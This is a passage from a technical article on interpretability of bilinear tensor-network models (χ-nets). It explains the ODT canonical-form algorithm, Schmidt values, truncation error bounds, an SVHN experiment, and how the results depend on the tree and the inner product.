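In an appendix, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that privileged input and output bases, together with basis-dependent operations such as the entrywise product, "fix a gauge", and that a residual stream carries the privileged input basis through all the layers. If they are right, the coordinates between layers already have a fixed meaning, and no freedom of basis remains to be removed by a canonical form.

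The argument works in the case in the last row of the table. If 256 pixels enter the stream directly, coordinate 7 is the brightness of pixel 7 plus whatever the layers add to it. The argument depends on both the skip connections and the raw input. In the two-layer example, the inputs and the output had fixed coordinates and the layers contained entrywise products, yet $X$ changed $h$ from $(4,6)$ to $(10,16)$. The entrywise product constrains the hidden units inside a layer, but $X$ acts on the bond, and $L_{i+1}$ and $R_{i+1}$ undo it before any entries are multiplied. With a learned embedding, all layers of a residual stream share one basis, but the stream doesn't determine which one.

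The networks in the same paper have free choices of basis. The house-number classifier consists of a linear embedding into 128 dimensions, one bilinear layer and a linear unembedding, with no biases or normalisation. Without a skip connection, its two bonds have $2\times128^2=32{,}768$ free numbers. The language model has width 256 and separate, learned embedding and unembedding matrices. It normalises only once, before the unembedding, by dividing the whole sequence by the length of the first token's vector (up to a constant). That vector depends only on which of 4,096 tokens comes first, so preserving its length imposes at most 4,096 conditions on the 65,536 entries of a shared $X$. At least 61,440 free numbers remain, and $X$ need not be orthogonal.

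None of this affects the paper's proposed similarity measure, which depends only on the whole tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that the gauge matters only when one analyses the tensors of individual layers. Interpreting a single bond direction is such an analysis, so it still requires a rule for choosing $X$ in their networks.

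## Computing the canonical form of a trained bilinear network

Dooms and colleagues choose $X$ so that every bond is in its Schmidt basis, and they compute the Schmidt values from the whole unfolded tree. Their algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), uses only the weights. It applies to χ-nets, their name for stacks of bilinear layers with a constant input, placed between a linear embedding and a linear unembedding.

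A small network shows why the whole tree matters:

$$h=(10x_1^2,\;x_2^2),\qquad y=0.01\,h_1^2+h_2^2=x_1^4+x_2^4.$$

Suppose we want to rank the two hidden coordinates by importance. The first layer, written as a matrix with $h$ in the rows, has singular values 10 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. The second layer has 0.01 for $h_1$ and 1 for $h_2$. If we use the first layer alone, $h_1$ ranks far ahead of $h_2$, and if we use the second alone, it ranks far behind, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute equally to $y$.

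The factor of 10 is only a choice of gauge. If we divide $h_1$ by 10 and multiply its coefficient by 100, the output stays the same and the two coordinates now rank equally in each layer. Such rescaling can change the rankings from single layers but not the Schmidt values of the whole tree.

### The hierarchical singular value decomposition

ODT adapts a method that numerical analysts developed for large tensors. In *A new scheme for the tensor representation* (2009), Hackbusch and Kühn described a tensor by a binary tree of subspaces with orthonormal bases, and they could truncate this representation with ordinary singular value decompositions. Grasedyck then defined the hierarchical singular value decomposition in *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (2010). It consists of the Schmidt values of every bond in the tree and the Schmidt vectors of the branch below each bond.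 For a tensor with two indices, it is the ordinary singular value decomposition.

If the tensor is stored as a tree, we can compute these values and vectors without writing the tensor out in full. *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (Grasedyck and Löbbert, 2017) orthogonalises the cores from the leaves upwards, computes a Gram matrix for each bond from the root downwards, and takes the eigenvectors of each matrix. ODT does the same for a trained network. Because of weight tying, four Gram matrices cover all 15 bonds of a three-layer network.

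The architecture of a bilinear stack fixes the tree, so the tree is not part of the search. Grelier, Nouy and Chevreuil (2018) point out in *Learning with tree-based tensor formats* that the bond sizes needed for a given accuracy can depend strongly on the tree, and that finding the best tree is a combinatorial problem.

### The upward sweep

Write the core of layer $i$ as a matrix $F_i$, with the output bond labelling rows and the pair of input bonds labelling columns. $F_0$ is the embedding and $F_{L+1}$ the unembedding. The sweep uses the RQ decomposition, a variant of QR for wide matrices, which writes $F=KQ$ with a triangular $K$ and a $Q$ whose rows are orthonormal. (The usual letter for $K$ is $R$, but here $R$ is a weight matrix.) After averaging each layer's core over the order of its two inputs:

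1. Factor the embedding as $F_0=K_0Q_0$ and keep $Q_0$.
2. Multiply $K_0$ into both inputs of the next core, which becomes $F_1(K_0\otimes K_0)$.
3. Factor the result as $K_1Q_1$, keep $Q_1$, and go on in the same way.
4. After the last bilinear layer, multiply $K_L$ into the unembedding.

Each branch of the tree is now isometric, and the unembedding is the orthogonality centre.

In the example, the embedding and unembedding are identity maps. The first layer factors as

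$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second layer starts as the row $(0.01,\,0,\,0,\,1)$. It absorbs the factor 10 twice, once for each input, and becomes $(1,0,0,1)$, which removes the mismatch between the two layers. This row has length $\sqrt2$, so we keep $Q_2=(1,0,0,1)/\sqrt2$ and the unembedding becomes $\sqrt2$, the norm of the whole tensor.

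The online book of CompInterp, the project under which Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues publish this work, uses a singular value decomposition for step 3, keeping the orthonormal right factor and pushing the rest upwards. This sorts each bond by local importance, but the order doesn't matter because the downward sweep replaces it.

### The downward sweep

The Gram matrix $G_i$ for the bond below core $i$ is the product of everything outside one branch with its own transpose. For the topmost bond, only the unembedding lies outside the branch, so $G_{L+1}=F_{L+1}^\top F_{L+1}$.

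To move down past core $i$, we pick one of its two input bonds. What lies outside that bond's branch is everything above core $i$, the core itself, and the sibling branch that hangs from its other input. The sibling branch is isometric, so multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity matrix. This sets the two copies of the sibling's bond index equal, and we sum over it:

$$(G_i)_{jj'}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l,l'}(Q_i)_{l,jk}\,(G_{i+1})_{ll'}\,(Q_i)_{l',j'k}.$$

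The sum over $k$ is the trace over the second branch. The pseudocode of Dooms and colleagues contains only the line $G_i\leftarrow f_i^{*}\circ G_{i+1}\circ f_i$, where $f_i$ is the isometric core, and leaves this trace implicit. Anyone who implements that line literally gets a matrix that acts on pairs of inputs. In the example, with $G_3=2$, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

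which has one non-zero eigenvalue and says nothing about a single copy of $h$. After the trace, $G_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. Grasedyck and Löbbert write the sum out for each of the two branches, and in a symmetrised stack the two results are the same.

CompInterp's book derives the same formula from a lemma that decomposing $A\otimes B$ amounts to decomposing $A$ and $B$ separately. The book justifies the lemma by the uniqueness of the singular value decomposition, but the decomposition isn't unique when singular values repeat, as they can here. For example, if $A$ has singular values 2 and 1, then $A\otimes A$ has 4, 2, 2 and 1. The lemma still holds in the weaker sense that the product of the two decompositions is one valid decomposition of $A\otimes B$. The derivation above doesn't use the lemma.

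The last step is the eigendecomposition $G_i=V_i\Lambda_iV_i^\top$. The columns of $V_i$ are the canonical directions of the bond, and the entries of $\Lambda_i$ are the squared Schmidt values. Dooms and colleagues call these entries singular values. They are the singular values of $G_i$, but the network's singular values across that cut are their square roots.

A quick way to test an implementation is to compare the traces of the $G_i$. Because the rows of $Q_i$ are orthonormal, $G_i$ and $G_{i+1}$ have the same trace, and every trace equals the squared norm of the whole tensor. In the example, both traces are 2. To test the upward sweep, it is enough to check that the original and transformed networks give the same outputs on a few random inputs.

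### What the global form says about the example

Both eigenvalues of $G_2$ are 1, so the two hidden coordinates tie. ODT has corrected the two local rankings, but it has also lost any reason to prefer $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ as the directions, because

$$x_1^4+x_2^4=\Bigl(\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\frac{x_1^2-x_2^2}{\sqrt2}\Bigr)^2.$$

The pair on the right is just as canonical, as is any other rotation of the two. A small change to the coefficient of $h_1^2$ breaks the tie:

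| Coefficient of $h_1^2$ | Output | Layer 1 alone | Layer 2 alone | Schmidt values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $2x_1^4+x_2^4$ | $h_1$ first, 10 to 1 | $h_2$ first, 1 to 0.02 | 2 for $x_1^2$, 1 for $x_2^2$ |
| 0.01 | $x_1^4+x_2^4$ | $h_1$ first, 10 to 1 | $h_2$ first, 1 to 0.01 | 1 and 1, directions undetermined |
| 0.005 | $\tfrac12x_1^4+x_2^4$ | $h_1$ first, 10 to 1 | $h_2$ first, 1 to 0.005 | 1 for $x_2^2$, 0.5 for $x_1^2$ |

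The local rankings are the same in all three rows, while the global one follows the output.

### Truncation and its error bound

To shrink bond $i$ to size $r_i$, we keep the first $r_i$ columns of $V_i$ and multiply them into the core below and into both inputs of the core above. Because the weights are tied, this truncates every copy of the bond. The number of copies halves from each bond to the next, from $2^L$ at bond 1, just above the embedding, to one at the topmost bond, for a total of $2^{L+1}-1$.

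As in a chain, each truncation is an orthogonal projection of the whole tensor, and the squared error is at most the sum of the squared Schmidt values discarded at all the cuts. Each copy of a bond is a separate cut, so

$$\|T-\tilde T\|^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{L+1}2^{L+1-i}\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad\varepsilon_i=\sum_{a>r_i}s_{i,a}^2,$$

where $s_{i,a}$ are the Schmidt values of bond $i$. For a relative error of at most $\epsilon$, it is therefore enough that each bond discards no more than a share $\epsilon^2/(2^{L+1}-1)$ of the squared norm.

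The bound printed by Dooms and colleagues has the same denominator but a different numerator. Their condition compares the squared Frobenius norms of the Gram matrix before and after truncation. The eigenvalues of $G_i$ are already squared Schmidt values, so in terms of Schmidt values the condition reads

$$\sum_{a>r_i}s_{i,a}^4\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{2^{L+1}-1}\sum_as_{i,a}^4.$$

This doesn't guarantee the claimed error. Suppose a three-layer network of width 256 with 256 outputs has one Schmidt value of 1 and 255 values of $1/\sqrt{255}\approx0.063$ at its topmost bond. The small values make up half of the squared norm but only 1/256 of the sum of fourth powers. The printed condition therefore allows us to discard all of them, with a claimed relative error of at most 24 percent, when the true error is 71 percent.

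Fourth powers always underestimate the discarded share, so the printed rule is never stricter than the correct one. Replacing the squared Frobenius norms with traces corrects it. *Multilevel Adaptive-Rank Methods for Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives the usual rule for such trees, which also uses squared singular values and allows each node to discard a part of norm at most $\epsilon\|T\|/\sqrt{2d-3}$ for $d$ leaves. With eight leaves, $2d-3$ is 13, whereas the network has 15 bonds. The count is two lower because a tensor without an output index has no bond above the root, and the two bonds just below the root then describe the same cut.

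For three layers, the same reasoning as for chains shows that ODT's squared error is at most 15 times the smallest possible, so the error itself is at most 3.9 times the smallest possible. *Singular value decompositions over ∗-algebras with applications to tensor decompositions* (2026) likewise bounds the squared error for any tree, with the number of internal edges as the factor. For balanced trees with $d$ leaves and no output index, *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives a factor of $\sqrt{2d-3}$ for the error itself, or 3.6 for eight leaves. These bounds all concern the error in the tensor, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

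In the example with $y=x_1^4+x_2^4$, cutting $h$ to one dimension discards 1 at each of two copies, so the bound on the squared error is 2. The true squared error is 1 whichever direction we keep, but the truncated network depends on the direction. Keeping $x_1^2$ leaves $x_1^4$, which does not depend on $x_2$. Keeping $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/\sqrt2$ leaves $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$, which is symmetric in the two inputs.

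Dooms and colleagues also say that the truncated network keeps its isometric cores. Grasedyck and Löbbert warn that truncation will probably destroy this property, and it does in the example. If we keep $x_1^2$, the core $Q_2=(1,0,0,1)/\sqrt2$ shrinks to the number $1/\sqrt2$, which doesn't have length one. The unembedding is still $\sqrt2$, although the norm of the truncated tensor is 1. One should therefore repeat both sweeps before reading off norms or Schmidt values from a truncated network.

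### Cost

For a network with $L$ layers of width $h$, Dooms and colleagues give an operation count of $O(L\cdot h^4)$. Factoring an $h\times h^2$ matrix takes on the order of $h^4$ operations, as does multiplying $K$ into the next core. Computing a Gram matrix also takes on the order of $h^4$ operations if we sum over the second branch as we go. Forming the $h^2\times h^2$ matrix first would take on the order of $h^5$ operations and, for width 256, require storing 4.3 billion numbers. The eigendecomposition takes only on the order of $h^3$ operations. Grasedyck and Löbbert also derive $h^4$ scaling for their orthogonalisation, but their measured running times grew more like $h^3$.

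According to Dooms and colleagues, memory becomes a limit before time does, because a full core has $h^3$ entries. At width 256, the core has 17 million entries. At width 4,096, which is common in language models, it would have 69 billion and take up about 275 gigabytes in single precision.

We can avoid storing full cores by staying with the weight matrices. For a symmetrised bilinear layer,

$$FF^\top=\tfrac12\,D\bigl(LL^\top\odot RR^\top+LR^\top\odot RL^\top\bigr)D^\top,$$

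and a Cholesky decomposition writes this as $KK^\top$ with a triangular $K$. If $K$ is invertible, it does the job of the RQ factor. We replace $D$ by $K^{-1}D$ and multiply $K$ into the next layer's $L$ and $R$. A similar formula gives the Gram matrices on the way down. When the number of hidden units is comparable to $h$, the cost per layer falls to order $h^3$. The price is precision, because $FF^\top$ squares the singular values. In the example $L_1$ and $R_1$ are identity matrices, so $FF^\top=D_1D_1^\top$ has diagonal entries 100 and 1, and $K$ again has 10 and 1.

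### The house-number experiment

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed on house fronts. They converted the images to greyscale, added Gaussian noise, and trained on the combined "train" and "extra" parts of the dataset. The main model is the three-layer network from the previous section, with width 256 and biases in every bilinear layer. A softmax turns its ten outputs, one per digit, into probabilities. Training ran for 20 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, an initial learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. This strong weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1 percent per step at the initial learning rate, which may itself favour networks with few important directions.

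For each depth, they compared the χ-net with an ordinary ReLU network:

| Layers | Test accuracy, χ-net | Test accuracy, ReLU baseline | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 |

A linear model reaches only 23 percent. In the abstract, Dooms and colleagues describe the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to the baseline's, but in an appendix they describe it as near-parity. Near-parity is the fairer description, since the χ-net is behind by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth. Each entry is a single figure without a spread over training runs. They add that more epochs help ReLU networks but don't always help χ-nets.

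They then applied ODT to the three-layer model and removed the directions with the smallest Schmidt values. Accuracy did not fall until about 70 percent of the dimensions were gone, and removing about 90 percent caused only a small drop. These are measurements, so the error in the printed bound doesn't affect them.

Some of this saving comes from the architecture. Only the ten outputs lie above the topmost bond, so at most ten of its 256 Schmidt values can be non-zero, even in an untrained network. If the 70 percent weights the four bonds equally, removing the other 246 directions accounts for 24 of those percentage points. The rest must come from removing directions that affect the tensor, or from low rank that training produced.

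The loss behaved less regularly, dipping after about 90 percent of the dimensions were removed and then rising steeply. Dooms and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network may consist of a backbone that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail destabilises the model and removing all of it helps.

### Effective bond dimensions

The clearest contrast in the paper is between ODT and a singular value decomposition of each layer separately:

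| Bond | Effective dimension, ODT | Effective dimension, layer-by-layer SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 83.4 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 165.9 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 229.2 |

Bond 0 lies just above the embedding and bond 3 just below the unembedding. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in their workshop slides, *Introducing χ-nets*, saying that ODT exposes global low-rank structure "much better than local SVD". ODT is almost certain to do better at bond 3, because its value there can't exceed 10.

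The paper gives no formula for the effective dimension. A common measure is the participation ratio $(\sum_aw_a)^2/\sum_aw_a^2$, which is $n$ for $n$ equal weights and close to 1 if one weight dominates. The ratio depends strongly on the choice of weights. For one Schmidt value of 1 and ten of 0.3, it is 8.4 with the Schmidt values as weights and 3.3 with their squares.

The ODT column is easier to interpret with a model calculation. Suppose the first two layers only pass on 14 linear functions of the pixels, by multiplying them with the constant, and the root then computes a quadratic function in which all 14 are equally important. The other two bilinear layers thus contribute nothing non-linear. In the unfolded tree, only two of the eight leaves then carry pixels and the other six carry the constant. At bond 0 the constant therefore has 6/8 of the squared norm. At bond 1 it has 2/4, and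 at bond 2 it has none. With squared Schmidt values as weights, the participation ratios are

$$\frac1{0.75^2+0.25^2/14}\approx1.8,\qquad\frac1{0.5^2+0.5^2/14}\approx3.7,\qquad14,$$

against the reported 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3. With unsquared values they would be 7.5, 11.2 and 14, a much worse match. The agreement doesn't prove that Dooms and colleagues used this formula, but it suggests that the three-layer network is close to a single quadratic layer acting on roughly 14 linear features.

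Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 "for all layers", which Dooms and colleagues take to be the intrinsic dimensionality of the dataset. Bond 3 must be an exception, since its limit is 10. In the accuracy table, the one-layer network is only 1.6 points less accurate than the three-layer one. So the effective dimension of 2.1 at the bottom mostly reflects how often a low-degree function in a deep tree has to use the constant, not that two directions of pixel space are enough.

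The SVD column is harder to assess, because the paper doesn't say whether it uses squared values too.

### Edge detectors, digits and the constant

Each row of the embedding is a pattern of weights over the pixels, which Dooms and colleagues call an atom. After ODT, the most important atoms have coherent spatial structure. Some are edge detectors confined to one part of the image, and others look like rough digits. The constant has its own direction, which matches only the appended 1, although the algorithm doesn't enforce this separation. The model calculation above would predict this, because its Gram matrices have no entries that mix the constant with the pixels.

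For the bilinear layers, the paper shows how strongly each pair of canonical input directions contributes to an output direction. In the first two layers, these interaction matrices are sparse and products with the constant make up about 90 percent of their norm, so these layers mainly add up a few atoms. The root is denser and combines many of the directions it receives. Dooms and colleagues note that decomposing each layer separately misses this structure.

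They also extracted an image for each digit by contracting the root with the digit's unembedding row and tracing the eigenvectors of the resulting symmetric matrix back to the pixels. Because the lower layers are not linear, this tracing included only the products with the constant. The leading eigenvector for each digit looks like a typical example of that digit, and the second positive eigenvector is often its most salient stroke. Negative eigenvectors tend to be strokes that would turn the digit into another one, such as a stroke that closes the upper part of a 5 and would make it look like a 9.

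These eigenvectors also help explain individual predictions. One test image of a 3 looked much like a 9. The largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9, so 3 scored slightly higher.

The digit images are weaker evidence for the canonical directions than they may seem. The output label gives each image its meaning, as in the single-layer work of Pearce and colleagues. The eigenvectors require isometric lower cores, since otherwise they would depend on the gauge, but they don't require the Schmidt basis. Rotating the bond rotates the matrix and its eigenvectors together, so the image stays the same. ODT could therefore return any rotation of tied directions without changing any digit image. The atoms are the canonical directions themselves, so they are more direct evidence of whether those directions are features, though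 an atom that looks like an edge may not be a unit that later layers use.

### One image model, and no data in the decomposition

All of these findings come from one small image classifier. Dooms and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect deeper models to have harder-to-interpret interactions across several layers. The SVHN network hardly tests this expectation, since its first two layers are nearly linear.

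They also did not decompose a language model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes interpretability as the least developed area it covers apart from tokenisation. CompInterp (2025) announced work on convolutional networks and transformers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues have since applied the Gram recursion to a two-layer attention-only language model, but they used it to measure how similar the model's training checkpoints are, not to find or interpret bond directions. They note that the approach excludes most leading architectures because their activation functions are not polynomials.

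The algorithm's independence from data also has a drawback, because ODT weighs all input directions equally, including patterns that never occur in a photograph. It also measures terms by their coefficients, although the size of a term depends on the input. If a pixel pattern has strength 10 in a typical image, a quadratic term with coefficient 0.1 contributes as much as a linear term with coefficient 1, but only a hundredth as much to the squared norm of the coefficients. The 90 percent share of constant interactions therefore doesn't mean that the first two layers are 90 percent linear on real images. Grelier and colleagues define the norm of a function as its average squared value over a distribution of inputs, which accounts for these differences. Dooms and colleagues describe including input statistics as ongoing work.

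## How the result depends on the architecture and on the inner product

ODT, the algorithm from the last section, removes the gauge freedom of a tree tensor, but its output still depends on the choice of tree and inner product. Several trees can represent the same function, and each has its own Schmidt values. These values also depend on the inner product, which defines the lengths of vectors and which vectors are perpendicular.

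### One polynomial, two trees

Take the two networks for $x_1^2x_2^2$ again. The first multiplies $h_1=x_1^2$ by $h_2=x_2^2$, and the second squares $h_3=x_1x_2$.

To find the Schmidt values at one branch, reshape $T_{ijkl}$ into a matrix with $ij$ in the rows and $kl$ in the columns, both in the order 11, 12, 21, 22. The two networks give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&\tfrac12\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\\tfrac12&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&0\\0&\tfrac14&\tfrac14&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

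The first matrix has singular values $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with directions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ or any rotation of them. The second has one singular value, $\tfrac12$, with direction $x_1x_2$. This direction is perpendicular to both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so the two canonical forms share no directions.

The polynomial itself has exactly one fully symmetric tensor. Usevich and colleagues use this one-to-one correspondence between polynomials and symmetric tensors in their proofs. Here the symmetric tensor has the entry $\tfrac16$ for each of the six arrangements of two 1s and two 2s:

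$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&\tfrac16\\0&\tfrac16&\tfrac16&0\\0&\tfrac16&\tfrac16&0\\\tfrac16&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are $\tfrac13$ for $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac16$ for each of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so this matrix matches neither network.

The three results differ because symmetrising layer by layer covers only the orderings that keep each pair of inputs together. A two-layer tree pairs the first input with the second and the third with the fourth, but we could also pair the first with the third or the fourth. Averaging either network's tensor over all three pairings gives the symmetric tensor. With three layers there are 315 such arrangements. Averaging over them would require storing the polynomial's coefficients directly, and a polynomial of degree 8 in 256 variables has about $5\times10^{14}$ of them.

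The two networks are also not isolated alternatives. A first layer that computes all three hidden values allows

$$y=\alpha\,h_1h_2+(1-\alpha)\,h_3^2$$

for any number $\alpha$, because $h_1h_2=h_3^2$ for every input.

| $\alpha$ | Values for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | Value for $x_1x_2$ | Squared norm of the tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
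| 10 | 5, 5 | 4.5 | 70.25 |

No gauge transformation connects these rows. Their outputs are identical, so they have the same training loss, and which one training produces depends on the weight penalty, the starting weights or the course of training. The row with $\alpha=\tfrac13$ is the symmetric tensor, which has the smallest norm because full symmetrisation is an orthogonal projection.

The example is more familiar if we set $x_2=1$ and use it as the constant input, so that the function is $x_1^2$. The first network squares $x_1$ in its first layer and passes the result on by multiplying it by the constant, while the second network passes $x_1$ on and squares it in the second layer. The Schmidt values are the same as before, so the canonical directions depend on which layer does the squaring.

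How often should we expect this? It requires a quadratic relation between hidden values, such as $h_1h_2=h_3^2$. A layer with 256 hidden values has 32,896 products of two of them, whereas a polynomial of degree 4 in 256 variables has about 183 million coefficients, so random weights are unlikely to produce a relation. This fits the finiteness theorem of Usevich and colleagues. For the architectures it covers, they conjecture that almost every network is the only one of its architecture that computes its function, up to reordering and rescaling the units. (With a single output, their theorem requires at least a cubic activation in the last hidden layer, so it would not cover the function $x_1^2x_2^2$.)

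A network with two outputs can still have alternative versions if its weights are special. For example, the network for $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2$ has Schmidt values $(2,2)$ at one branch in the first version and $(2.83,\,2)$ in the second. Training may also lead to special weights. For instance, a layer that passes on the constant, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ already has the relation $x_1\cdot x_1=1\cdot x_1^2$.

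### A defect, or a correct description of the network?

We can see the dependence on the tree as a defect. If two networks agree on every input but the method returns perpendicular directions for them, those directions describe the wiring rather than what the networks compute. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They call depth "an implementation choice" and the basic units of computation "functional, not architectural", because we can often flatten a computation that spans several layers or spread it over more. They propose holding the network's input-output behaviour fixed and searching for the decomposition with the shortest description. Such a search could replace the first network for $x_1^2x_2^2$ with the second, which needs one intermediate value instead of two.

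The same paper also gives the opposing argument. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. For $x=(2,3)$, the hidden values of the first network are 4 and 9. An explanation that computes $x_1x_2=6$ as an intermediate step gets the right output, but the network doesn't use that step. No linear combination of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ equals $x_1x_2$, so changing the basis on the bond wouldn't produce this product either.

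The network in the row with $\alpha=10$ computes $10x_1^2x_2^2-9x_1^2x_2^2$, which equals $x_1^2x_2^2$. Deleting the hidden value $h_3$ makes the output ten times too large. The tree's large Schmidt values reflect this sensitivity, while the symmetric tensor's values don't. But the large values don't mean that the function itself is large or complicated.

The tree is therefore the right object to use when pruning or editing a particular network. Claims about the task, or about what another network trained on it would learn, also require checking that the directions persist when the depth changes or the network is retrained.

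### Units and the inner product

For $y=x_1^4+x_2^4$, the function from the last section, the Schmidt values at one branch are $(1,1)$. If we measure $x_1$ in units twice as large, its numerical value halves, the formula becomes $y=16x_1^4+x_2^4$, and the Schmidt values become $(16,1)$. With units half as large, they are $(\tfrac1{16},1)$. The outputs are the same in all three cases, but the ranking changes. In a three-layer network, where terms can have degree 8, doubling a unit can change a Schmidt value by a factor of 256.

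A change of units acts on an open index, so it is not a gauge transformation. The choice of unit matters little when comparing pixels with each other, since they all measure brightness, but it matters when comparing a pixel with the constant. If we store brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the coefficient of a term with $k$ pixel factors is divided by $255^k$, so the terms that use the constant take up a larger share of the norm.

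So far, every calculation has used the Frobenius inner product, which multiplies matching entries and sums the products. *Positivity-preserving extensions of sum-of-squares pseudomoments over the hypercube* (2020) explains that on symmetric tensors this is the apolar inner product of polynomials, also named after Bombieri, and that orthogonal changes of the variables leave it unchanged. It is a sensible default when all inputs share a unit, because it needs no data and treats all directions in input space equally. Stretching a single input is not an orthogonal change, which is why it could turn $(1,1)$ into $(16,1)$.

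Another option is to weight the inputs by how they vary in the data. Let $\tilde x=(1,x)$ be the input with its constant and $M=\mathbb E[\tilde x\tilde x^\top]$ its second-moment matrix. We multiply the embedding by $M^{1/2}$ on the input side and then run ODT as usual. Doubling the unit of $x_1$ divides its second moment by 4. With four copies of the input, this multiplies the first Schmidt value by $\tfrac1{16}$, which cancels the factor 16. Because $M$ includes the constant, moving the zero point of an input makes no difference either.

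Under this weighting, patterns that are rare in the data count for almost nothing, though an auditor may be looking for them. The weighting also treats the leaves of the tree as if each received an independent input. For $y=x_1^4$ with a standard normal $x_1$, the squared norm under $M$ is 1, while the true average of $y^2$ is $\mathbb E[x_1^8]=105$.

We could instead define the inner product of two functions as the average $\mathbb E[f(x)g(x)]$, with the same $x$ at every leaf and, for example, independent standard normal inputs. This depends only on the functions, so all networks for $x_1^2x_2^2$ have the same squared norm, $\mathbb E[x_1^4x_2^4]=9$. But the average doesn't split into one factor for a branch and one for the rest of the tree, because both depend on the same $x$, so it gives no Schmidt decomposition of the tree at the bond.

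We can still use the average to compare the hidden values themselves. For $h=(x_1^2,x_2^2)$,

$$\mathbb E[hh^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two squares are no longer perpendicular, since both are nonnegative. The eigenvectors are $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2-x_2^2$, with eigenvalues 4 and 2. The eigenvalues are therefore no longer tied, but each eigenvector mixes the two terms of $y$. If we subtract the means first, the matrix becomes $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ and the eigenvalues are equal again.

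*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) combined such data statistics with a measure of what the next layer uses. The first step decorrelates and rescales the activations. The second computes the derivatives of the next layer's values with respect to these rescaled activations, averages their pairwise products over the dataset, and takes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. For $y=h_1^2+h_2^2$ with standard normal $x$, the first step leaves the rotation undetermined, because the centred matrix is a multiple of the identity. The derivatives are $(2h_1,2h_2)$, so the second step uses a multiple of $\mathbb E[hh^\top]$ and again selects $x_1^2\pm x_2^2$.

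An earlier version took derivatives of the final layer instead of the next one. According to *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the switch was meant to make interactions between neighbouring layers sparser. In a deep linear network, the local (next-layer) version reduces to a singular value decomposition.

The outputs need an inner product too. Suppose a classifier feeds two outputs, $5x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $5x_1^2-x_2^2$, into a softmax. The plain inner product gives $x_1^2$ the Schmidt value 7.07 and $x_2^2$ the value 1.41. But adding the same amount to every output doesn't change the softmax, so $x_1^2$ has no effect on the prediction. If we remove the common part of the two outputs before measuring lengths, the values become 0 and 1.41.

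A finer choice is the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. It measures how strongly a small change in the outputs alters the predicted distribution. But $p$ depends on the input, so we would have to average this matrix over data, and the method would no longer use only the weights.

For a classifier, removing the common part has little downside, since it can't affect any prediction. The choice of inner product on the input side depends more on the purpose. Second moments suit questions about typical behaviour, and the plain inner product is safer if rare inputs matter. Gauderis and colleagues also let the interpreter choose the measure of error, and suggest natural data for matching observed behaviour and data from interventions for causal claims.

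### Comparing networks without choosing directions

If the directions depend on so many choices, one alternative is to work only with quantities that no gauge transformation can change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this to compare two networks. Their tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between the whole tensors $A$ and $B$:

$$\operatorname{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

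The goal is a measure that needs no dataset, is unaffected by differences in the weights that don't change the function, and takes little enough compute to use on large networks. Comparing raw weights doesn't meet these requirements because reordering the hidden units changes the score but not the function, and comparing outputs requires a dataset.

A recursion from the inputs upwards computes the inner product without writing out either tensor. Start with $N_0=I$ and compute, for each layer,

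$$N_i=D_A\bigl(L_AN_{i-1}L_B^\top\odot R_AN_{i-1}R_B^\top+L_AN_{i-1}R_B^\top\odot R_AN_{i-1}L_B^\top\bigr)D_B^\top,$$

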